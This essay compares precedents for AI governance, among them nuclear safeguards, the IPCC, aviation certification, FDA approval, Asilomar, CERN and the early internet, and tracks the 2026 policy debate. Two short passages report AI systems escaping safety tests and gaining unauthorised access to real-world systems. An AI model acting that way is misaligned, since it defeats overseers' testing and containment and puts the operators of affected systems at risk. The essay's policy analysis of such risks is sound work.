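# Comparing historical precedents for AI governance: nuclear control, climate assessment, aviation, drug approval, biotechnology, CERN and the internet

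## Why AI policy argues from precedents, and what the main ones are

AI governance means the laws, institutions and voluntary practices through which governments and companies try to steer artificial intelligence. Much of it still consists of proposals, and the people who write them usually cite older institutions as precedents, such as the agency that inspects nuclear plants, the panel that assesses climate science, and the authorities that certify aircraft or approve drugs. The purpose of comparing these precedents is to find out which are sound guides, and for which parts of AI governance.

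In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever chose the nuclear precedent. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. Under their plan, any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They had some hope that tracking computing hardware and energy use would make this workable. They did not want licences or audits of this kind for projects below the threshold.

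Five weeks later, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, published a reply titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. In it, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that a nuclear weapon cannot be built without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. AI, by contrast, is mostly software made for mass use, and open-source releases spread it further. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left no doubt about the bomb's danger.

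The two sides were partly talking about different things. Altman and his OpenAI colleagues had in mind a few enormous projects, which can be traced through the chips and electricity they use. Afina and Lewis had in mind AI in general, though they granted that training it can take supercomputers and heavy investment. Both sides used precedents. Afina and Lewis preferred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for product releases, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Telecommunication Union as models for international work. Altman and his colleagues took the IAEA as the guide for future systems and the internet as the guide for present ones. They wrote that the risks of the systems of 2023 seemed in line with those of other internet technologies, so society's likely approaches would be adequate.

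### What comes along with a precedent

A precedent is an earlier technology, institution or episode that someone offers as a guide to governing AI. An analogy is the underlying claim that AI resembles the precedent in ways that matter for governance. A person can value a precedent without accepting the analogy. For example, they may admire the design of the IAEA's inspection system and still deny that AI is anything like uranium.

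People who name a precedent for AI governance usually assume answers to several questions without arguing for them. Someone who calls for an IAEA for AI assumes that the problem is the spread of a dangerous capability, that states should deal with it together, and that inspectors would find something to count. Someone who calls for an FDA for AI treats a model as a product with a manufacturer, a launch date and side effects that trials can reveal before sale. In *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that comparisons with international bodies such as the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN (the European physics laboratory) influence which of AI's problems people think need global governance, whether they want a new organisation for them, and whether they believe anyone could set one up.

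Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by subject: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and how it affects the world around it. Some of them suggest opposing policies. People who see AI as a field of science will tend to favour openness and free publication, while those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will think of arms races and proliferation. Maas holds that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is fair for loose metaphors but too generous for precedents, which often rest on factual claims that can be false, such as the claim that inspectors could detect a secret training project.

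One case in the review concerns the word "cyberspace", which the US military used for over a decade to refer to the internet and related systems. The military treated cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Because a domain needs forces to defend it, this vocabulary helped to expand the military's role in cybersecurity and to bring about US Cyber Command. It also affected how lawyers applied international law to online operations. The word already implied that the internet resembles a battlefield, so nobody had to argue for the comparison.

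Framing has a limited effect, though. Maas cites a 2011 experiment that described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". The "virus" group put more weight on public-health measures, but law-and-order answers were still the majority in both groups. Maas advises people to stop looking for the correct metaphor and get better at examining the ones in use, by asking what else AI could be compared to, which features the comparison hides, and which existing regulators it would put in charge.

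### Eight precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Its statute was approved by 81 nations in 1956 and came into force in July 1957 (IAEA, 2016). Nuclear technology is dual-use, so the agency had to promote peaceful uses while ensuring, as far as it could, that its help did not serve military ones. Its main tool is safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures used to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The first inspection was a design check on a three-megawatt reactor in Norway in 1962, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then obliged states without nuclear weapons to place all their fissile material under safeguards, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear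 safety*. Afina and Lewis have doubts about copying the agency, but they call its record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They add that it found North Korea's violations but could not reverse them.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, when governments faced a large and scattered body of climate research and had not agreed on what it showed. Scientists assess the published studies, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The panel has no power to give orders to governments or anyone else.

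Aviation is regulated at both the international and national levels. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 so that aircraft could cross borders under compatible rules, and the convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum standards. National authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, rather than ICAO, certify each new aircraft design before an airline may carry passengers in it.

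Two disasters led to the modern system of drug approval in the United States. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that a new drug works. Under this kind of rule, called pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it.

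Scientists working with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, acted before the government did. They voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974, and about 140 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated hazard of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into biosafety guidelines that were binding on the laboratories it funded.

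CERN is a particle physics laboratory with no regulatory role. Twelve European states founded it near Geneva in 1954 because no single one could afford the accelerators that the field had come to need. Its member states pool money and equipment, publish the results, and keep the laboratory out of military work.

The early internet is the precedent for light regulation. In the 1990s, engineers agreed on technical standards in open, voluntary bodies, and anyone could launch a service without prior approval. Under this model, known as permissionless entry, the law deals with harms after they occur. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protected online services from liability for what their users posted. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI explains that whether chatbot makers have the same protection may depend on an analogy. They may have some protection if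 a chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for its output if it creates its own content.

Encryption export controls are mostly a warning. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials wanted to stop foreigners from getting codes that the government could not break. Programmers spread the software anyway, over the internet and once as a printed book of source code, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

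These arrangements were less deliberate than they look in hindsight. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues this from Röhrlich's research into the IAEA's history. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. Eisenhower's proposal for it was also meant to shape the new world order and to turn public attention away from the military atom. States adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. So a precedent's enabling conditions, meaning the circumstances the original institution needed in order to work, are political as well as physical.

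### What is being governed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but models have since improved and it is now far from one. Developers train a frontier model by running vast amounts of data through a network on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the weights are no harder to copy than any other large file.

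Compute usually means the hardware and processing used to train and run models. Frontier training takes so much of it that a developer needs large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The difference between compute and software explains much of the 2023 dispute. OpenAI's leaders thought compute might be controlled much as uranium is, while Afina and Lewis focused on software, which gives an inspector nothing tangible to track.

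Developers also differ in how they release their models. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can monitor and withdraw. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023 and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done since. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, including by removing restrictions the developer trained into them, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

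Private companies build nearly all frontier models, whereas states largely controlled the risky nuclear technologies in the mid-1950s. Röhrlich lists this difference among the common objections to the nuclear comparison. It also matters for several of the other precedents, because a treaty binds governments, and governments would first have to control, or at least know, what a handful of AI firms are doing.

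### The argument in December 2026

By March 2024, the search for a single solution had already faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper divides AI governance into four functions, or jobs for institutions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and keeping collective security. But in 2026, as AI models grew more capable, proposals built on a single precedent returned in large numbers.

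Washington considered several precedents within a few months of 2026. In June a US export-control decision led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, temporarily. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed in a written answer that August that Dutch and other European users had lost access because of a purely American decision in which Europe had no say. In early July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan declared that "There will not be an FDA for AI", a remark reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month officials were weighing another precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)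 traces the plan partly to AI companies' frustration with improvised government interventions, and notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. In August the White House finalized a milder, voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it had still not released the text. The FDA idea still had support, and Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was calling for FDA-style approval of AI.

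Internationally, nuclear control was the leading comparison. In September a candidate for UN secretary-general asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, added infectious disease to the list of global risks that the world has governed before. On 22 September leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. OpenAI's founders had sketched a similar body in 2023. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were among the countries that did not sign, according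 to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 23 September leading AI developers, including Altman, urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

The Chatham House reply's claim that the danger is hypothetical has become harder to defend. The September signatories could cite AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, though such incidents do not prove a threat to the species. The reply's other argument, that it is difficult to control how the technology spreads, still holds. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy judged an IAEA for AI unlikely for much the same reason as Afina and Lewis.

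To compare precedents, an analyst first picks one governance function and states the problem so that more than one precedent could answer it. The analyst then chooses the candidates, including failures, and scores AI and every candidate on the same characteristics in one table, called a feature matrix. The next step is to compare the strongest candidates with each other and check whether AI offers the enabling conditions that each of them needed. The analyst then finds out which precedents the builders of existing AI institutions actually used. Finally, the analyst combines the results into a portfolio of precedents, each serving the function it fits best. In practice, this would probably mean a regime complex, in which several institutions overlap and none is in charge of the rest.

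## Choosing the question and the precedents to compare

### One function at a time

No single precedent can guide AI governance as a whole, because the institutions people cite do different jobs. The IPCC assesses evidence and the IAEA checks whether states have kept their promises, so there is little point in asking which is the better model for AI. Analysts can compare precedents once they pick one governance function and look for institutions that have tried to perform it.

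The wording of the question can also favour one precedent over others. "Who should inspect AI data centres?" assumes the IAEA's method, whereas "How could governments find out whether others are respecting a limit on training?" has several possible answers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of them. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, check whether governments have adopted good regulations and sometimes whether they enforce them, while the IAEA sends inspectors.

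Ho and colleagues, who work at AI companies and universities, list eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. In their analysis, setting standards helps to harmonise national regulation and monitoring compliance helps with rivalry between states, but neither helps with the other problem. So a precedent that is useful for one part of regulation can be useless for another.

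The paper then groups these functions into four imagined institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. Its precedents include Gavi, which negotiates vaccine supplies for low-income countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety research, like CERN or the fusion experiment ITER. The paper does not present this grouping as complete or as the best one.

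*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is broader. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models and includes 35 often-cited precedents and 24 that Maas and Villalobos thought promising but neglected. The table gives a selection, with the nearest equivalent among the four institutions just described.

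| Model | Often-cited precedents | Neglected precedents | Nearest of the four institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity; the UN panel on ozone depletion | The Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7; OECD; climate treaty conferences; Asilomar guidelines | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | None of its own |
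| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization; ICAO; IAEA; FATF | Europe's programme for monitoring air pollution across borders | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards; arms control treaties; export-control groups | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board; Interpol's "red notices" | The World Health Organization's emergency alerts; the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | None |
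| International joint research | CERN; ITER; the International Space Station; the Atomic Development Authority | The James Webb Space Telescope | AI Safety Project (safety research only) |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi; the Global Fund; the IAEA's fuel bank | The UN's climate technology centre | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The two lists differ most clearly on the Atomic Development Authority, which would have run the world's dangerous nuclear activities under the failed Baruch Plan of 1946. Ho and colleagues treat it as a precedent for sharing access, because it would have held a powerful technology on behalf of many countries. Maas and Villalobos put it under joint research, as an example of an international monopoly, and mention it again among abandoned schemes for controlling technology. The lists also differ on CERN, which Ho and colleagues treat as a model for safety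 research only. Several proposals that Maas and Villalobos review would have a "CERN for AI" build advanced systems, which is far more contentious.

The IAEA causes the most confusion. It appears under both coordination and enforcement, its fuel bank under access, and the accident convention it administers under emergencies. So a call for "an IAEA for AI" could mean any of four jobs.

Ho and colleagues put the work of the OECD and the G7 under the same function as scientific assessment, though the IPCC tries to establish what is happening and the G7 tries to agree on what to do about it. Their list also has no model for emergencies, which looks like a more serious gap since AI systems escaped from safety tests in 2026. Because both lists cover international bodies, neither includes national regulators such as the FDA. Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that their scope is narrow. States can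 also regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt existing organisations, and in recent years they have often preferred these routes to founding new ones.

Borrowing by function is still common. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the IAEA as a guide to compliance and emergency response, and the IPCC as a guide to risk assessment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which uses the seven-model catalogue, goes into more detail about one function, verification. It sketches what a verification regime for compute would have to confirm: how much computing a training run used, the type and size of the resulting model, whether the developer completed safety tests before release, and what limits on deployment the developer declared. Unlike a general call for an AI agency, this proposal is specific enough to compare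 with what IAEA inspectors do.

### A technology, an institution or a moment

People also need to decide what kind of thing they are comparing. "Nuclear" can refer to a technology, an institution or a moment in history, and each offers different lessons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University found that scholars use the word in all three ways.

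In 1939, physicists knew that a fission bomb might be possible, but nobody had built one, and some of them wondered whether to keep their results secret. This is a precedent for researchers who expect dangerous AI and have to decide what to publish, but it is of little use to someone designing an inspectorate.

The IAEA changed a great deal over time. Maas and Villalobos, drawing on critics of the IAEA model, note that it opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Comparisons with the IAEA should therefore specify a year, because the agency of 1957 is not a precedent for a new AI agency that starts with the inspection powers of 1997.

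In reactor licensing, a national regulator decides whether a particular plant may operate, and the operator must make the case that it is safe. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that AI developers could submit similar safety cases before large training runs. He separates this proposal from three others: an international agency that monitors national regulators, a treaty that denies advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies train frontier models. Readers can therefore accept licensing and reject the rest, which is much harder when someone presents "the nuclear model" as a package.

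The precedents also have to be of the same kind. Choosing between the IAEA and the early internet, for example, means comparing an agency with a technology. It is easier to compare reactors, which needed a licence, with websites in the 1990s, which did not, because both cases concern who may launch something and whose permission they need.

Historical moments are the hardest precedents to use. Studies in Hatz's review describe 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including international ownership of nuclear technology. A precedent like this may help reformers judge when to act, but it offers little guidance on what to build. It can also go out of date. Hatz notes that earlier studies often used the 1940s as their comparison, when nuclear technology was new, while recent ones tend to use the IAEA and later treaties.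 She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

### How cases get selected

Most comparisons begin with a short list of famous cases. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and scored them in a table. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply their governance models to AI. He also wanted technologies that differed in important ways, to draw a wider range of lessons.

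This is a sensible way to test proposals already in circulation, but it can't show that the best precedent is among them. It also introduces a bias that social scientists know well.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) uses an example from economics to show the problem with studying only successes. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown quickly often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had tightly controlled labour during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that this control had helped. They also needed to know whether governments in slow-growing countries had controlled labour as tightly, but they had not studied those countries.

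Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 (unions were free) to 4 (unions were illegal, completely under government control or facing severe violence), and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the whole developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%. The pattern that had persuaded people came from their choice of countries, though Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

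Researchers chose the East Asian countries by region, but the region happened to grow fast, so the effect was much the same as choosing countries for their growth. Choosing famous institutions may have a similar effect, because institutions that succeed tend to be remembered. Roughly two in five of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist, and hardly anyone proposes them as models for AI. Suppose an analyst studies the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC and finds that each has a permanent secretariat and a very broad membership. These features may explain why the three have lasted, but many of the defunct organisations may have had them too.

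Vermeer partly avoids this bias by including encryption controls, which largely failed. Maas and Villalobos rely less on famous precedents because they add neglected ones, but they chose these for their promise, and they say they did not always assess how well the institutions in their catalogue work. Frequent citation of a precedent is not evidence that it succeeded.

Failed and abandoned schemes therefore belong in the set. Besides the Baruch Plan, Maas and Villalobos mention proposals from the early and middle twentieth century to put military aviation under global control. In AI governance, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, modeled on the IPCC, but the initiative became the Global Partnership on AI instead. Failures are most useful when compared with a success in the same field. After difficult negotiations, states agreed on inspections for chemical weapons,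 but they did not do so for biological weapons. Comparing the two treaties reveals more about what verification depends on than studying either alone.

Geddes recommends sampling cases at random when there are too many to examine them all. That is rarely practical here, because few institutions have attempted any one function and researchers need a long time to understand each institution. A reasonable minimum for each function is one failed attempt and one precedent that nobody is promoting.

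Precedents from before the nuclear age can also help. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces the international regulation of technology back to the International Telegraph Union, which states founded in 1865 because telegraph lines crossed borders. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop on how general-purpose technologies change societies. Nuclear weapons were not the obvious starting point for that question, and the organisers chose cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including one about technologies that displaced workers.

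### What scholars do with the nuclear precedent

Hatz's review is the fullest account of how researchers use a single precedent, nuclear control. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "atoms for peace" and "CERN", and then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. That left 43 works, which she divided into four problem areas.

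The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where the main dispute is over secrecy. Katja Grace studied Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment in the belief that secrecy will preserve their lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can harm deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires.

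Research on international security has produced more theory. Most scholars in this group reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has far more uses than a weapon. Some prefer "technology race". Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent competition. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the danger is particularly high when rivals are closely matched. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.

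Researchers who study international institutions often cite the IAEA as a model, and they often criticize it. Most stress its limits, and many conclude that it would be a mistake to copy any single institution whole. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about verification. After studying nuclear arms control, he argued that the problems of verification might become manageable if inspectors focused on hardware such as chips and governments prepared the methods early.

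The work on domestic safety regulation is the newest and most optimistic. It examines the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and regulators in aviation, medicine and finance. It recommends that developers be required to show that risks are below a threshold set in advance, and it draws on nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Scholars draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary to describe strategic competition, and for cautionary examples of policies that failed or that succeeded for reasons absent from AI. It also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once took very radical ones seriously.

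The review is good evidence that scholars use the precedent in these ways, but weaker evidence that the precedent helps them. It has the selection problem Geddes described, because all 43 works had to draw on nuclear experience to be included. A writer who examined the comparison, found nothing useful in it and recommended nothing would have had trouble qualifying. The review also lacked a matching set of works on aviation or public health, which might have offered better vocabulary and better warnings.

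### Are the domains too different?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear comparison fails because AI is a different kind of technology. First, they say, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that a few countries can withhold from the rest. Chips come closest, and they admit that a handful of companies dominate the supply. But smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance. They allow that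 superintelligence might change this.

Afina and Lewis had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, citing the intangible nature of software and the lack of hard scientific evidence that AI poses a catastrophic risk. The contrast they drew with Hiroshima may be overstated. According to RWTH Aachen's essay, it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders that they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

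Both pairs of critics still favor some precedents. Horowitz and Kahn recommend the FDA, ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Afina and Lewis suggest the FDA, the IPCC and the European laboratory that oversees testing for genetically modified food, and they like the telecommunication union because states regularly revise its radio rules. But medicines and airliners also differ from AI, since they are not general-purpose technologies and nobody can copy an airliner by downloading it. If difference alone ruled out a precedent, it would rule out the FDA and ICAO too. The critics must therefore mean that some differences matter for some jobs. Horowitz and Kahn want to manage a technology that is already widely available, and the IAEA is indeed a poor guide for that.

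Belfield addresses a narrower problem, the training of the largest models. He argues that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. But he assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and he concedes that his proposals would be much less appealing if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. The disagreement about chips is therefore partly about facts, and more evidence could settle it.

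Hatz replies that such critics overlook the uses of an analogy that require little similarity. She is right that an analogy can widen the options. Governments once discussed international ownership of nuclear technology, which shows that such an idea can get a hearing, however little AI resembles uranium, but not that it would work. Horowitz and Kahn object that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of it.

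She is mostly right about vocabulary too. "Arms race" proved useful partly because scholars who tried to apply it to AI had to explain where it failed. But borrowed terms can also bring in undefended assumptions, as happened when the US military began to call the internet a domain. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests a stable balance like that of the Cold War, though it leaves open whether states could detect a rival's bid for superintelligence in time and agree on what counts as one.

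Her case is weaker for warnings, because some warnings depend on the domains being different. Inspectors can follow uranium but have nothing similar to follow in software, so an agency that tried to inspect software the same way would probably fail. Other warnings depend on a similarity. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This applies to AI only if today's governments would reason as the Soviet government did. They may well, but critics are entitled to ask for evidence.

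The critics are right that copying a mechanism requires similarity, but only in the features that make the mechanism work. IAEA safeguards depend on nuclear material being scarce, necessary for a bomb and easy to detect. Advanced chips are scarce and, for now, necessary for the largest training runs, but they emit no radiation and are harder to find. Nuclear technology also has no direct equivalent to releasing model weights. An inspectorate for large data centres could therefore borrow from the IAEA, but one for open-weight models would need a different precedent.

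## Scoring AI against rival precedents in a feature matrix

A feature matrix compares all the precedents on the same features, so nobody can judge the IAEA on its inspectors and the internet on its economics. The table in Vermeer's RAND report is a compact example, with four characteristics for each technology.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
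|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses a risk to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barriers to entry are high for developers | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Has physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no column for AI. Vermeer thinks that AI is too varied for one set of answers and that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. Readers who want to rank the precedents have to score AI themselves.

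### How Vermeer coded the four technologies

Some cells make sense only for a particular period. The internet gets a "no" for risk because its early developers saw no overt threat to human safety or national security, though they worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. Concern about attacks on critical infrastructure came much later. So the cell describes the internet of the 1970s and 1980s, and someone coding today's internet would surely write "yes".

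The genetic engineering column also describes a specific period. A footnote to the table explains that it covers biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and that lessons from it must be "quite nuanced" because both the technology and the perceived threats have changed. Vermeer also treats biological weapons as a separate technology, so the table classes genetic engineering as not dual-use. This is debatable even for 1975, since the Soviet Union was then building a large secret biological weapons programme.

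The row on physical assets is harder to follow. Nuclear inspectors can watch fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, and biologists work with cell cultures or human subjects that are already under strict rules. The internet gets a "yes" because governments gained some control over it through its equipment. Encryption also runs on computers, as Vermeer notes, but it gets a "no" because the valuable part is knowledge and software. That is arguably true of the internet's protocols too, so someone else scoring the matrix might well have given both technologies the same answer.

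Vermeer says the four rows are only some of the characteristics that matter, chosen because each is shared by one or more of the examples. The report names others elsewhere, including whether a technology's main uses are public or private and whether people agree on its risks.

The conclusions are conditional:

- If AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then parts of nuclear governance may be useful. Something like an IAEA for AI might help, provided other countries could enjoy the benefits of AI without building their own infrastructure.
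- If AI poses minimal risks, governments could follow the internet model. They would fund promising research that lacks commercial backing and leave most standards to private bodies.
- If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer leans towards genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers to agree on rules, and warns against the example of encryption.

The nuclear scenario also depends on agreement that certain dangers need to be avoided, a condition missing from the table's four rows. Vermeer writes that such agreement might be the most important motive for rivals to cooperate, but doubts that it will emerge for AI.

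### Barriers to entry in 2026

Two of the four questions are fairly easy to answer for AI. It is dual-use, and by late 2026 there is little doubt that it poses a security risk, even in models that anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

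Barriers to entry are harder to code because they depend on what someone is trying to enter. Training a frontier model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis. It projects $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. These figures are modelled, not taken from company accounts, but they suggest that very few organisations can afford to train frontier models.

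In the same analysis, the cost of matching the previous frontier falls from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions. Latecomers can start from a published open-weight model, and can train on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's data on individual models are consistent with this. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth as much computing power for training as OpenAI did, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

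Estimates of the delay between closed and open-weight models vary with the measure:

- Epoch put the average at four months for the period from January to May 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got a similar result, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
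- For hacking skills the delay is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- *What comes next with open models* gives a much wider range of 6 to 18 months.

The estimates may differ partly because developers can tune their models, knowingly or not, to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work. Still, none of these estimates exceeds a year and a half, which is much shorter than the years a state needs to develop a nuclear weapon.

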